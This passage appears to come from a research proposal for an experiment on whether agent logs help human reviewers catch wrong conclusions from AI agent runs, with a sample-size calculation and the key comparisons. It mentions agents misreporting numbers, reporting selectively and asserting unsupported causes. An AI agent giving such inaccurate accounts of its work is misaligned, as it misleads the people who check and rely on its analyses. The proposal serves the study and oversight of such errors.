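Each reviewer would judge eight conclusions from real agent runs, four of them wrong. The errors should be ones that agents actually made, and independent analysts should agree on them beforehand. They should include misreported numbers, calculations of the wrong quantity, selective reporting and unsupported causes. Some runs should have fewer than ten log entries and others more than 300. Researchers would then measure four things:

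- the share of wrong conclusions that reviewers reject for the right reason
- the share of correct conclusions that they reject
- the time they take
- how confident they are in their wrong judgements

Detecting an increase from 50% to 65% in the share of wrong conclusions caught, with 80% power at the usual 5% level, would take about 170 independent judgements in each group. Each reviewer would make four judgements, which wouldn't be independent. If the correlation between them were 0.2, each group would need about 270 judgements, or 68 reviewers, for a total of about 400 reviewers across all groups. This would be expensive but feasible, since Law and colleagues recruited 180 people for their two experiments, although reviewers with suitable skills would be harder to find.

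The most important comparison would be between code alone and code with the full log, for reviewers without an assistant. If the log helped them reject more wrong conclusions without rejecting more correct ones, the designers' claim would hold for human readers. If it helped only reviewers with an assistant, it would be useful mainly as input for other models, and people would have to check the evidence those models cited. Reviewers with the log might instead finish sooner and feel more confident but catch no more errors, as happened with SymGen.
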